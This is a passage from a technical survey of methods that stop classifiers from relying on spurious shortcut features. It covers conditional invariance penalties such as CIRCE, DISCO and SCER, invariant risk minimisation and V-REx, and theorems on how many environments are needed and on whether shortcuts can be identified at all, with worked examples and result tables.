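The penalty helps because reweighted estimates are noisy. In the running example, a tenth of the examples carry half the weight, so a weighted average is about as noisy as an ordinary average over 36% of the data. For a linear model, the penalty limits the model's coefficients along the direction in which the average input differs between attribute values. This leaves fewer models to choose from without excluding the best one that uses only core features.

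Makar and colleagues also bound the effect of imperfect invariance. If the MMD in the reweighted distribution is at most τ, the risk after any correlation shift exceeds the reweighted risk by less than 2τ. The bound requires the representation to determine the label exactly, but the noisy core feature in the running example does not.

Because a model can overfit the penalty, settings are chosen in two steps. The first step discards models whose MMD on validation data differs significantly from zero. The second selects the most accurate of the remaining models. This requires the attribute to be recorded in the validation data too, and the test may miss a real difference when a group is very small.

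Puli and colleagues' nuisance randomisation (2021) also starts from a distribution in which the label and the attribute are independent. But Kavak and colleagues report that Puli's group considers conditional invariance too restrictive, because the most informative representation sometimes has to depend on the attribute. Kavak and colleagues reply that they penalise only the final prediction, so the internal layers may still use the attribute. They add that a predictor built on the Puli group's representation would not be stable if the attribute's association with the label changed.

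The earlier example of a feature that is 1 only when Y and Z are both 1 helps explain the disagreement. Suppose the classes are equally common and Z = 1 in 90% of cases with Y = 1. A model that uses the feature's value as its prediction of Y is right 95% of the time. If Z = 1 in only 10% of those cases, the model's accuracy drops to 55%. That is still better than the 50% of a constant predictor, the only kind that conditional invariance allows here.

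### An adversary that sees the label

An adversarial penalty trains a second network to predict the attribute from the representation, while the main network learns to make this prediction harder. For conditional invariance, the adversary must also take the label as input.

In the running example, an adversary given only the core feature C can predict the shortcut Z with 74% accuracy, because both features are related to the label. The main network would therefore be penalized for using C. An adversary given the label is already 90% accurate, and adding C does not improve its predictions. Adding a representation that contains Z would raise its accuracy to 100%, so the main network would be penalized only for using Z.

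If the adversary's loss is logarithmic, the most that the representation can reduce this loss equals the conditional mutual information between the representation and the attribute given the label, which is zero only under conditional invariance. But a real adversary may miss some of the dependence, which makes the penalty too small.

The adversarial baseline of Kavak and colleagues repeats three updates. The first trains the main network and its classifier to predict the label. The second freezes the main network and trains a separate classifier for each attribute. The third reverses the gradient and changes the main network so that those classifiers do worse. Their description does not list the label as an input to the attribute classifiers, so this baseline appears to enforce marginal invariance.

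### CIRCE: one regression in advance

Pogodin and colleagues designed CIRCE to move part of the conditional calculation out of the training loop. It relies on a characterisation of conditional independence from 1980. The representation φ(X) is independent of Z given Y exactly when

E[g(φ(X)) × (h(Z, Y) − E[h(Z, Y) | Y])] = 0

for all functions g and h with finite variance. The term in parentheses is a residual, the part of the attribute information that the label does not predict. If no function of the representation is correlated with any such residual, conditional invariance holds.

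In the running example, the average of Z is 0.9 when Y = 1, so the simplest residual, Z − E[Z | Y], is 0.1 when Z = 1 and −0.9 when Z = 0. In both classes, the shortcut has a covariance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 with this residual, and the core rule has a covariance of zero.

A penalty based on this residual alone would not detect the rule that outputs 1 whenever C and Z are equal. The covariance between the rule's output and the residual is 0.054 in one class and −0.054 in the other, so the two cancel. CIRCE avoids such cancellations by multiplying the residuals by features of the label.

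The method has three steps:

1. Before training, use a held-out set of labels and attributes to fit a regression that predicts kernel features of Z from Y. This step does not need the inputs X.
2. For each training batch, subtract the regression's predictions from the attribute features to obtain the residuals.
3. For every pair of examples in the batch, multiply the similarities of their representations, labels and residuals, and average the products.

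An earlier kernel penalty, HSCIC, needs three times as many regressions as CIRCE, and two of them must be rerun on every batch because they involve the representation, which changes during training. CIRCE's regression is fitted on a held-out set, which can be far larger than a batch. Under favourable conditions, the regression's contribution to the error in the estimated penalty shrinks with the fourth root of the held-out set's size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The rest of the error shrinks with the square root of the batch size. CIRCE therefore learns the relation between label and attribute reliably, but it still cannot measure how the model treats minority examples from a batch that contains none.

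### DISCO: conditional distance correlation

Kavak and colleagues base their penalty on distance correlation. For each pair of examples in a batch, they measure the distance between the two outputs and the distance between the two attribute values. After subtracting row and column averages, they multiply the two sets of distances entry by entry and average the products. For ordinary Euclidean distances, the true value of this measure is zero only when the output and the attribute are independent.

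To condition on the label, DISCO repeats the calculation around each example in the batch, giving more weight to examples with similar labels. It then scales each result to between 0 and 1 and averages them. This works for continuous and categorical variables, and for several attributes at once. But when labels are categorical and the weights cover only one class, the calculation still depends on the few minority examples in that class.

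Each reference example has its own weights, so it needs its own table of adjusted distances. A batch of n examples needs n tables of n × n entries each, so memory grows with n³. For n = 1,024, this is about 1.07 billion numbers, or 4.3 gigabytes at 32 bits each. The variant DISCOₘ uses less memory because it takes only a random 20% of the batch as reference examples.

The single-shot version, sDISCO, uses every reference example without storing the adjusted tables. Let a_kl and b_kl be the distances between examples k and l in output and attribute, and let w_k be the weight of example k for one reference example. Expanding the product of the adjusted distances gives

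V = Σ_kl w_k w_l a_kl b_kl + (Σ_kl w_k w_l a_kl)(Σ_kl w_k w_l b_kl) − 2 Σ_k w_k (Σ_l w_l a_kl)(Σ_l w_l b_kl).

The other terms cancel because the weighted rows and columns of an adjusted table sum to zero. If W contains the weights, with one row per reference example, and A and B contain the distances, the matrix products WA and WB give the inner sums for all reference examples at once. The first term comes from W(A∘B), where ∘ multiplies matching entries. Every stored matrix is n × n, so memory grows with n² (about 4.2 megabytes per matrix for n = 1,024), but the number of arithmetic operations still grows with n³.

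On a 24-gigabyte graphics processor, the naive version ran out of memory at a batch size of 1,024. sDISCO took 29.1 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 28.3 for CIRCE. DISCOₘ and conditional MMD had already run out of memory at 768.

### DISCO's results on six datasets

DISCO appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Kavak and colleagues tested it on two synthetic regression tasks and four classification tasks:

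- dSprites: images of shapes, with the target tied to vertical position and horizontal position as the spurious attribute.
- Blob: images of two bright spots, only one of which should influence the prediction.
- YaleB: photographs of faces, with the direction of the head as the label and the direction of the light as the attribute.
- FairFace: photographs labelled by sex, with skin tone as the attribute.
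- Waterbirds: a version with equally common bird types and matching backgrounds in 90% of training images.
- MultiNLI: the sentence pairs from the earlier sections.

The first two columns of the table give R², the share of variation in the target that the model explains. The next three give balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) in percent, and the last gives worst-group accuracy. All values are means with standard deviations across runs.

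| Training method | dSprites | Blob | YaleB | FairFace | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.417 ± 0.037 | 0.281 ± 0.017 | 60.7 ± 1.2 | 74.4 ± 1.0 | 73.0 ± 3.2 | 61.6 ± 1.0 |
| ERM, unbiased training data | 0.757 ± 0.023 | 0.889 ± 0.001 | 97.6 ± 0.9 | 90.4 ± 0.7 | 90.8 ± 0.8 | – |
| DISCOₘ | 0.688 ± 0.018 | 0.759 ± 0.015 | 80.4 ± 2.7 | 86.0 ± 0.6 | 86.7 ± 0.9 | 75.1 ± 0.7 |
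| sDISCO | 0.687 ± 0.016 | 0.751 ± 0.014 | 77.0 ± 1.2 | 85.0 ± 1.0 | 87.4 ± 0.8 | 76.0 ± 0.7 |
| CIRCE | 0.606 ± 0.021 | 0.748 ± 0.015 | 68.1 ± 2.6 | 82.2 ± 0.6 | 89.4 ± 1.0 | 51.6 ± 6.9 |
| HSCIC | 0.568 ± 0.033 | 0.470 ± 0.022 | 70.8 ± 3.5 | 74.8 ± 1.3 | 85.3 ± 1.2 | 71.6 ± 2.0 |
| Adversarial | 0.467 ± 0.034 | 0.647 ± 0.046 | 69.2 ± 1.1 | 84.6 ± 0.6 | 84.5 ± 1.7 | 35.6 ± 5.8 |
| Conditional MMD | – | – | – | 82.4 ± 0.6 | 85.3 ± 1.9 | 62.7 ± 0.7 |
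| Group DRO | – | – | – | 84.0 ± 1.2 | 86.5 ± 0.9 | 75.5 ± 1.0 |

On the five datasets with an unbiased comparison, DISCOₘ recovers between 53% and 80% of the performance that ERM loses to the bias. Its clearest advantage is on YaleB and dSprites, where the attribute is continuous. On the last three datasets, the better DISCO variant is 0.5 to 2.0 points ahead of group DRO, a form of group-robust training that focuses on the groups with the highest loss. Given the spreads, this is weak evidence of an advantage.

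No estimator is best on every dataset. CIRCE does best on Waterbirds, but on MultiNLI it scores ten points below ERM. The adversarial method does even worse there, possibly because its attribute classifiers are not given the label or because adversarial training is hard to tune.

Kavak and colleagues used information about the attribute to choose settings. They selected models on an unbiased validation set for every dataset except MultiNLI, where they used worst-group accuracy. They tried 36 combinations of settings for each DISCO variant, 48 for conditional MMD, 108 for HSCIC and 125 for CIRCE. They suggest that the larger search may explain CIRCE's lead on Waterbirds, though CIRCE still did poorly on MultiNLI. They also added label noise to the first five datasets to make models more likely to rely on shortcuts, so the Waterbirds scores are not comparable with those from the standard version.

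The sDISCO figures come from a corrected implementation, because Kavak and colleagues found an error in their code while revising the proofs. The correction raised the result on YaleB from 69.4% to 77.0% and on dSprites from 0.619 to 0.687, but lowered it on Blob from 0.788 to 0.751.

Moving the dSprites shapes horizontally, which should not affect the prediction, changed it by an average of 0.058 for sDISCO and 0.064 for both CIRCE and HSCIC, on a target with a standard deviation of 0.2. When the shapes were moved vertically, which should change the prediction, R² was 0.72 for sDISCO but about 0.60 for the other two. The penalties removed similar amounts of reliance on the attribute, but CIRCE and HSCIC lost more of the useful signal. This comparison used only one trained model per method.

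### SCER: penalising differences between group means

SCER, the penalty on group means mentioned earlier (Park and colleagues, November 2025), computes two directions from those means. The spurious direction is the average difference between attribute values within a class, and the core direction is the average difference between classes at the same attribute value. The penalty increases as the classifier's weights align with the spurious direction and decreases as they align with the core direction. SCER adds this penalty to the group DRO loss.

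Park and colleagues motivate the penalty with a model in which each group's representations follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, and the groups where attribute and label disagree are almost absent from training. In the typical case, the worst-group error is

Φ(½ S − ½ K),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, S measures the classifier's reliance on the spurious direction, and K measures its reliance on the core direction. With S = 1 and K = 2, the error is 31%. Reducing S to zero while K stays the same lowers it to 16%.

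Unlike a distance, the spurious term can be negative, so on its own it would reward a classifier for relying on the attribute in the opposite direction. The group DRO loss has to prevent this.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with the spread over three runs for SCER. In MetaShift, the task is to classify images as cats or dogs, and the attribute is whether the background is indoor or outdoor. ColorMNIST consists of coloured digits, and in this version the colour agrees with the label in 80% of training images. A quarter of its labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that ignores colour can be right at most about 75% of the time.

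| Test set | ERM | Group DRO | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 78.6 ± 1.0 | 91.2 ± 0.2 |
| CelebA | 62.6 ± 1.5 | 89.0 ± 0.7 | 91.4 ± 0.1 |
| MetaShift | 82.6 ± 0.4 | 85.6 ± 0.4 | 86.7 ± 0.8 |
| ColorMNIST | 30.9 ± 2.7 | 73.1 ± 0.1 | 73.6 ± 0.2 |
| CivilComments | 63.7 ± 1.1 | 70.6 ± 1.2 | 74.0 ± 1.0 |
| MultiNLI | 66.8 ± 0.5 | 76.0 ± 0.7 | 76.8 ± 0.5 |

SCER matches or exceeds every other method that Park and colleagues compared, but on each dataset the closest competitor is within 0.8 points. They used group labels in validation to choose settings by worst-group accuracy, and they copied many of the baseline figures from earlier papers.

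The choice of baseline matters most on Waterbirds, where SCER leads group DRO by 12.6 points in the table but by only 1.0 point (91.7% to 90.7%) in a separate comparison with a version of group DRO that stops training early. In that comparison, SCER leads by 1.3 points on CelebA and 4.4 on MultiNLI.

Park and colleagues also varied the weights of the two penalty terms to separate their effect from that of group DRO. When colour agreed with the label in 95% of ColorMNIST training images, worst-group accuracy was 70.7% without the penalty, 71.6% with either term alone and 72.8% with both. On CelebA, it rose from 89.0% without the penalty to 91.1% with the spurious term alone. But with the core term present, raising the spurious term's weight from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy slightly, from 91.0% to 90.7%. The 89.0% figure is identical to the group DRO result copied from an earlier benchmark, so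 differences in training may account for some of the gain.

SCER's advantage was larger when one ColorMNIST group was missing from training. Its worst-group accuracy was 59.6% ± 1.0, compared with 44.1% ± 6.2 for group DRO and 9.7% ± 5.4 for ERM. The general guarantee for conditional invariance does not cover this case, because there is no overlap. SCER can still estimate the effect of colour from the class that occurs in both colours, and this estimate is useful if colour changes the representation of the other class in a similar way. The validation set still contained the missing group, so it could have informed the choice of settings.

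## Do penalties for invariance across environments remove shortcuts?

The penalties described so far compare examples with different attribute values, so somebody has to record those values. Penalties for invariance across environments need only environment labels, such as the hospital each scan came from.

Invariance penalties assume that a spurious association varies in strength across environments, while the relation between the core feature and the label stays the same. Two random halves of one dataset are not useful environments because both contain the same associations. Shuffling data from several sources also destroys the information about how associations differ between them. For example, MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, shuffles together the work of different writers.

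### One classifier for every environment

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues look for a representation on which a single classifier is the best possible in every environment. Let Φ turn an input into a representation, let w turn the representation into a prediction, and let R_e be the risk in environment e. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) then solves

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

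subject to w minimising R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every e.

The problem has two levels because each constraint is itself a minimisation. Checking a single representation requires finding the best classifier on top of it in every environment. For squared or logarithmic loss, the best classifier outputs the average label given the representation. The constraint therefore requires this average to be the same in every environment, which is predictive invariance when there are two classes.

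Training a neural network this way is impractical, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. Doubling the representation and halving the classifier leaves every prediction unchanged, so they fix w at the number 1 and let Φ be the whole model. The practical version, IRMv1, minimises

Σ_e R_e(Φ) + λ Σ_e [d/dw R_e(wΦ) at w = 1]².

The derivative measures whether scaling all outputs slightly up or down would lower the risk in that environment. If it is zero in every environment, making the predictions more or less confident overall would not lower the risk in any of them.

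### Equal risk in every environment

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, propose a simpler penalty called V-REx. It minimises

Σ_e R_e(f) + β Var(R_1, …, R_m),

where m is the number of environments. A model that relies on a shortcut has a lower risk where the association is strong, so unequal risks are a warning sign. Making them equal can mean raising the risk in the easiest environment.

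The IRM and V-REx penalties differ when some environments are noisier than others. Suppose two clinics measure blood pressure, and one has a less precise device. The best prediction for a given patient is the same at both clinics, so IRM doesn't penalise it, but V-REx does because the errors are larger at one clinic. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) argues that V-REx lacked a theoretical justification and proposes a slightly different penalty with a rule for choosing its weight.

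### The running example in two hospitals

In the earlier example of two hospitals, Z agrees with the label in 90% of cases at hospital A and 70% at hospital B, and C agrees in 80% at both. If the hospitals contribute equally many cases, both features agree with the label in 80% of the pooled data, and exchanging C and Z would leave the pooled distribution unchanged. No method can then identify the shortcut from the pooled inputs and labels alone. Recording which hospital each case came from makes it possible to distinguish the features, because only Z's rate of agreement differs between hospitals.

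To compute the penalties, let the label and both features take the values −1 and +1, and let the loss be half the squared error. The derivative in IRMv1 is then E[f²] − E[fY]. For the predictor 0.6Z, the derivative is 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.8 = −0.12 at hospital A and 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12 at hospital B.

| Predictor | Risk at A | Risk at B | Derivative at A | Derivative at B | Risk if Z agrees only 10% of the time |
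|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6C | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.6Z | 0.20 | 0.44 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 1.16 |
| 0.44(C + Z), the ERM solution | 0.17 | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

Only the core predictor has zero derivatives and equal risks. After the reversal, ERM has a higher risk than a predictor that always outputs 0, which has a risk of 0.5.

The penalty also needs a large weight, because ERM's predictor has small penalties and a much lower average training risk than the core predictor. The core predictor has the lower total of risk and weighted penalty only if λ exceeds about 49 in IRMv1 or β exceeds about 40 in V-REx, and the training risks give no reason to choose values that large.

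### The coloured-digits experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on MNIST digits they had coloured red or green. The label indicates whether the digit is 0–4 or 5–9. As in the ColorMNIST test of SCER, a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that ignores colour can reach at most 75% accuracy. The colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

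The table gives accuracy in percent. The V-REx result comes from Krueger and colleagues, who used the settings of Arjovsky and colleagues.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| Minimising the highest environment risk | 88.9 ± 0.3 | 22.3 ± 4.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| V-REx | 71.5 ± 1.0 | 68.7 ± 0.9 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |

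Both penalties removed most of the reliance on colour without anyone specifying that colour was the spurious attribute. Minimising the highest risk did not, because it protects only against mixtures of the training environments, and colour predicts the label well in all of those.

This setup is favourable to IRM. The digits and class frequencies are the same in every environment, and Arjovsky and colleagues note that matching representations within each class across environments could in principle work as well as IRM. Krueger and colleagues also mark some results in their comparison as tuned on the test set, and such tuning would reveal the reversal.

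IRM did much worse when the mix of classes, digits or shades also varied between the training environments. In the hardest versions, it never beat chance with any of the 340 combinations of settings tried. V-REx beat chance in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials, depending on what varied, so it was more robust but still hard to tune.

### Too few environments

When there are several spurious attributes, a model can combine them so that their changes across environments cancel. Suppose two attributes each have unit variance within each class. Their class averages are ±2 and ±1 in environment A, and ±1 and ±2 in environment B, so their sum averages ±3 in both. A classifier can give the sum the same weight in both environments, which satisfies IRM's invariance condition, and using the sum lowers the risk. If both associations reverse at deployment, the sum will predict the wrong label.

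A third environment with averages of ±1 and ±1 would expose this combination, because the sum would average only ±2 there. Only the combination that gives both attributes zero weight would have the same average in all three environments.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that, in a linear model, whether IRM removes spurious features depends on the number of environments. The label shifts the averages of normally distributed core and spurious features, the input is a linear mixture of these features, and the amount of data is unlimited. If there are more environments than spurious features, every linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint and supports a non-zero classifier ignores the spurious features, apart from degenerate cases. If there are no more environments than spurious features, and the spurious averages are linearly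 independent, some representation that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint and has a lower risk than the ideal core model, so it scores better on IRM's objective. A predictor that uses only spurious features can also satisfy the constraint and outperform the core model in every environment where the combined spurious signal is strong enough.

Arjovsky and colleagues proved an earlier guarantee for linear models, but it requires even more environments. For inputs with 100 dimensions and a representation with five, it requires more than 115. They noted that two environments were enough in their experiments, and they left the non-linear case as an open question.

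Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a counterexample to the idea that a small invariance penalty rules out shortcuts. Their model uses only core features on inputs close to those of the training environments, and all features elsewhere. With 100 spurious features and a suitable radius for what counts as close, it differs from the ideal model on at most about four training inputs in a million, so its penalty is tiny. In an environment far from all the training ones, it behaves like a model trained with ERM. If the spurious features' associations with the label reverse strongly enough there, its error rate can exceed 97%.

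The theorem shows that such a model exists and scores well on the penalised objective, but not that ordinary training would find it. IRM evidently found a better model on the coloured digits. Still, the penalty alone cannot rule out the model in the theorem, and the same argument applies to V-REx. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that ERM should do about as well if the training environments are varied enough to leave no such gaps.

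### What the practical penalty misses

In each environment, IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all the outputs by a common factor would reduce the loss. A predictor whose individual predictions are wrong can still pass this check if the errors cancel. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with the same structure as the two hospitals. Here, the core feature agrees with the label in 90% of cases, and the spurious attribute agrees with it in 80% of cases in one environment and 75% in the other.

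| Predictor | Output if C = 1, Z = 1 | Output if C = 1, Z = −1 | Training risks | Risk if Z agrees only 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Core feature only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Lowest risk with zero IRMv1 penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The last predictor is slightly too confident when the two features agree and not confident enough when they disagree. These errors cancel in the derivative, which is zero in both environments. After the reversal, the predictor does worse than ERM, although the penalty was supposed to prevent this.

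The damage here affects confidence but not accuracy, because all three predictors choose the label that C indicates and so are right 90% of the time in every environment. Kamath and colleagues prove that the problem can persist even with infinitely many training environments, so it is separate from the shortage of environments that Rosenfeld and colleagues describe.

The two-hospital example largely avoids this problem. Among predictors that treat the two labels symmetrically, only 0.6C and the constant 0 have a zero derivative at both hospitals. But this holds only for the true distributions. With 400 scans per hospital, the core feature's measured agreement would typically differ from 80% by about two percentage points, so even the core predictor would have a small penalty. Kamath and colleagues found IRM very fragile to such sampling errors.

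### Comparisons under equal tuning

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed, a suite that compares methods for new environments using the same procedure for choosing settings. Krueger and colleagues report that no method reliably outperformed ERM in that comparison. They added V-REx to it on four datasets: the coloured digits and three collections of object images from different sources or in different styles. They chose V-REx's settings on held-out data from the training environments. The table gives accuracy in percent.

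| Method | Coloured digits | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 67.5 ± 0.5 |
| IRM | 51.8 ± 0.1 | 78.1 ± 0.0 | 84.4 ± 1.1 | 66.6 ± 1.0 |
| V-REx | 52.1 ± 0.1 | 77.9 ± 0.5 | 85.8 ± 0.6 | 66.7 ± 0.5 |

Even on the coloured digits, IRM's 50-point advantage over ERM has disappeared, probably in large part because of how the settings were chosen. In the original training environments, colour alone predicts the label correctly for 85% of images and the digit's shape for at most 75%, so a model that uses colour does better on validation data from those environments. In the two-hospital example, a penalty weight of zero would also give the lowest validation risk. To choose a useful weight, a developer needs data in which the association is different, or some knowledge of how it will change.

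### Shortcuts that do not vary

The criticisms from 2020 and 2021 still stand, since most are theorems. Later work has mainly clarified what the environments must provide. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) states two necessary conditions for groups that an algorithm infers, but the reasoning also applies to recorded environments.

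The first condition is that every spurious association must vary across environments. Suppose the second shortcut V from the earlier example agrees with the label in 85% of cases at both hospitals. It then satisfies predictive invariance, so the best model under IRM's constraint uses both C and V. This could happen if both hospitals used the same brand of scanner, and the shortcut would then fail at a hospital with a different brand.

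The second condition is that each class makes up the same share of the examples in every environment, because otherwise even the core feature can violate predictive invariance. Chen and colleagues correct for this by weighting the examples so that the shares match.

### How much the environments must differ

An association that varies only slightly is almost as hard to detect as one that doesn't vary. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, a paper at ICML, measure this diversity with a number γ. For each spurious feature Z_j, they take its average given the core features C and find the largest difference in this average between environments:

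γ² = E[max_j (max_e E_e[Z_j | C] − min_e E_e[Z_j | C])²].

In the two-hospital example, the average of Z when C = 1 is 0.48 at hospital A and 0.24 at hospital B. When C = −1, the averages are −0.48 and −0.24. The hospitals differ by 0.24 for both values of C, so γ = 0.24. If Z agreed with the label in 85% of cases at hospital B instead of 70%, γ would be only 0.06.

Zhou and colleagues then ask how much data it takes to separate the core features from the spurious ones. Let d be the number of feature dimensions, k the number of core dimensions and m the number of environments. The critical number of examples per environment is proportional to

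k(d − k) / (mγ²).

No method can reliably find the core features with less than half this number, but at least one method can with more than twice this number, and its error shrinks as the data grows. Reducing γ from 0.24 to 0.06 therefore multiplies the required data by 16. If the spurious associations do not vary at all, no amount of data is enough.

These results assume normally distributed features, a label that depends linearly on the core features, and spurious features that shift in proportion to the label. The differences between environments must also cover every spurious direction, which takes at least d − k + 1 environments, the same number as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem. Image classifiers don't satisfy these assumptions, so developers can't use the formula to calculate how many scans to collect. But it suggests that adding one hospital with different practices may help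 more than adding many scans from similar hospitals.

### A computational barrier

Even with enough data, finding the core features can take too much computation to be practical. Zhou and colleagues show this by reduction from a problem in which the label depends on one hidden combination of a few input features. They assume that exhaustive search can find this combination from a moderate amount of data, but that no algorithm can find it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

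The proof uses data generated from this problem separately in each environment, plus one spurious feature whose association with the label varies between environments. An efficient algorithm that recovered the core direction from the combined data would also find the hidden combination, which contradicts the assumption. The proof needs only two environments.

The conclusion depends on the assumption. Zhou and colleagues drew inspiration for it from the planted clique problem (finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network), but they do not derive it from that problem. They also point out that a simple version of their starting problem is easy, because each feature's correlation with the label reveals the answer. Their result concerns specially constructed cases, and they do not claim that ordinary datasets resemble these cases.

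The construction is also less informative about removing shortcuts than the paper's title suggests. Its spurious feature is a separate column whose covariance with the label visibly changes between environments, so an algorithm could drop that column. The hard part is learning the core feature, whether or not the data contain a shortcut.

### Experiments on diversity

In a simulation with 20 features, four of them core, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features that an efficient method identified from 20% to 100%. In a separate test, using ten times as much data raised that share from 70% to 100%. On the hardest simulated cases, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. These simulations fit the theory well, but they use the kind of data the theory assumes.

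Zhou and colleagues also compared settings they describe as low and high diversity on three familiar datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, from low to high diversity.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 54 → 76 | 61 → 84 | – |
| CelebA | 76 → 89 | 82 → 90 | 85 → 91 |
| Waterbirds | 68 → 84 | 74 → 86 | 79 → 87 |

For CelebA and Waterbirds, "high diversity" means that the researchers reduced the spurious association shared by the environments from 0.9 to 0. This makes the shortcut less useful to every method, and ERM gains the most. IRM's lead over ERM shrinks from six points to one on CelebA and from six to two on Waterbirds, whereas it should grow if more informative environments were the reason for the improvement.

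The coloured digits are a more direct test, because the researchers varied how much the training environments differed. IRM leads by seven points at zero diversity and by eight at high diversity. But at zero diversity the environments contain no information about which feature is spurious, so something else must explain the seven-point lead. The task also differs from the original one. A model trained on grey images reached 93%, well above the original task's ceiling of 75%.

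As a check, Zhou and colleagues suggest training a model by ERM and measuring how much the correlation between each internal feature and the label varies across environments. The median variation was higher in the high-diversity setting of all three datasets, rising from 0.12 to 0.45 on the coloured digits. These results do not establish that the check predicts when IRM will help, because there are only six settings and the strength of the bias changes in four of them. But the check takes little compute, and a value near zero would be a reason to look for more varied environments before adding a penalty.

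## Can a shortcut be identified from inputs and labels alone?

Without environment labels, a developer has only pooled inputs and labels, and in general these do not determine which feature is the shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if it adds information about the label beyond the core feature in training but adds none in deployment. Part of the difficulty is that applying this definition requires deployment data, which the developer does not have yet.

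### Two worlds with the same pooled data

Suppose the two hospitals have the same number of cases, and the developer does not know which of the two features, F₁ or F₂, is the core feature. In World 1, the core feature is F₁, which matches the label in 80% of cases at both hospitals, while F₂ matches it in 90% at hospital A and 70% at hospital B. In World 2, the features swap roles. In both worlds, the features are independent of each other given the label at each hospital.

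The table gives the percentage of cases in which each feature matches the label.

| Features that match the label | World 1, A | World 1, B | World 2, A | World 2, B | Pooled, either world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 72 | 56 | 72 | 56 | 64 |
| Only F₁ | 8 | 24 | 18 | 14 | 16 |
| Only F₂ | 18 | 14 | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| Neither | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Hospital labels would distinguish the two worlds, but the pooled data are the same in both, so a method that learns from the pooled data alone will produce the same model in each. Suppose that model follows F₁, and the spurious feature's agreement with the label later falls to 10%. The model will then be right 80% of the time in World 1 and 10% of the time in World 2.

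More data would not help, and combining the features would help little. After this reversal, no rule based on F₁ and F₂ can average more than 55% accuracy across the two worlds, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### The general theorem

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this ambiguity is general. In their setting, the core features X_v cause the label through Y = g(X_v, ε), where the noise ε is independent of X_v. The model observes X = q(X_v, X_s), where X_s are the spurious features and q loses no information. The training data are a mixture of environments with shares α_e,

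P(X, Y) = Σ_e α_e P(X^e, Y^e),

and nobody has recorded which environment each example came from.

The theorem states that a second set of roles, X_v′ and X_s′, generates exactly the same P(X, Y). The new core features X_v′ differ from X_v and include at least one feature that was spurious in the original world. With a single core feature, the proof constructs the second world in three steps:

1. Draw X_s from its pooled distribution P(X_s) and treat it as the core feature.
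2. Draw the label from P(Y | X_s), using a random number that is independent of X_s. The label is now a function of the new core feature and independent noise, as the setting requires.
3. Draw X_v from P(X_v | Y, X_s) and treat it as the spurious feature.

The product P(X_s) P(Y | X_s) P(X_v | Y, X_s) equals P(X_v, X_s, Y), so the pooled data are the same as before. If there are several core features, the proof reclassifies only one as spurious. Step 3 can also differ between environments, as long as its average over them stays the same. In World 2, for example, F₁ matches the label in 90% of cases at one hospital and 70% at the other, which gives the required average of 80%.

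A method may still succeed on some datasets without environment labels, but the theorem implies that its success depends on some assumption that the pooled data cannot confirm.

### A mirror image of the coloured digits

The ambiguity can arise even when one feature predicts the label better than the other. In the coloured-digits experiment, shape matches the label in 75% of images, while colour matches it in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other. Lin and colleagues built a reversed version of this dataset, in which colour is the core feature. Colour matches the label in 85% of its images, while shape matches it in 80% in one environment and 70% in the other. When the two environments are pooled, shape matches the label in 75% of images and colour in 85%, in both datasets.

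In both test environments, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Environment labels | Shape is core | Colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the core feature alone | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL, which infers environments from the errors of an ERM model, matches IRM on the standard coloured-digits dataset but fails on its mirror image. Its training accuracy is similar on the two (72.5% and 74.0%), so a developer could not detect the failure during training. Success on the standard dataset is therefore weak evidence for any label-free method. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert report in *Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments* that their method's accuracy is comparable to that of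 methods with environment labels, but this result covers only the standard dataset.

### The same problem in graphs

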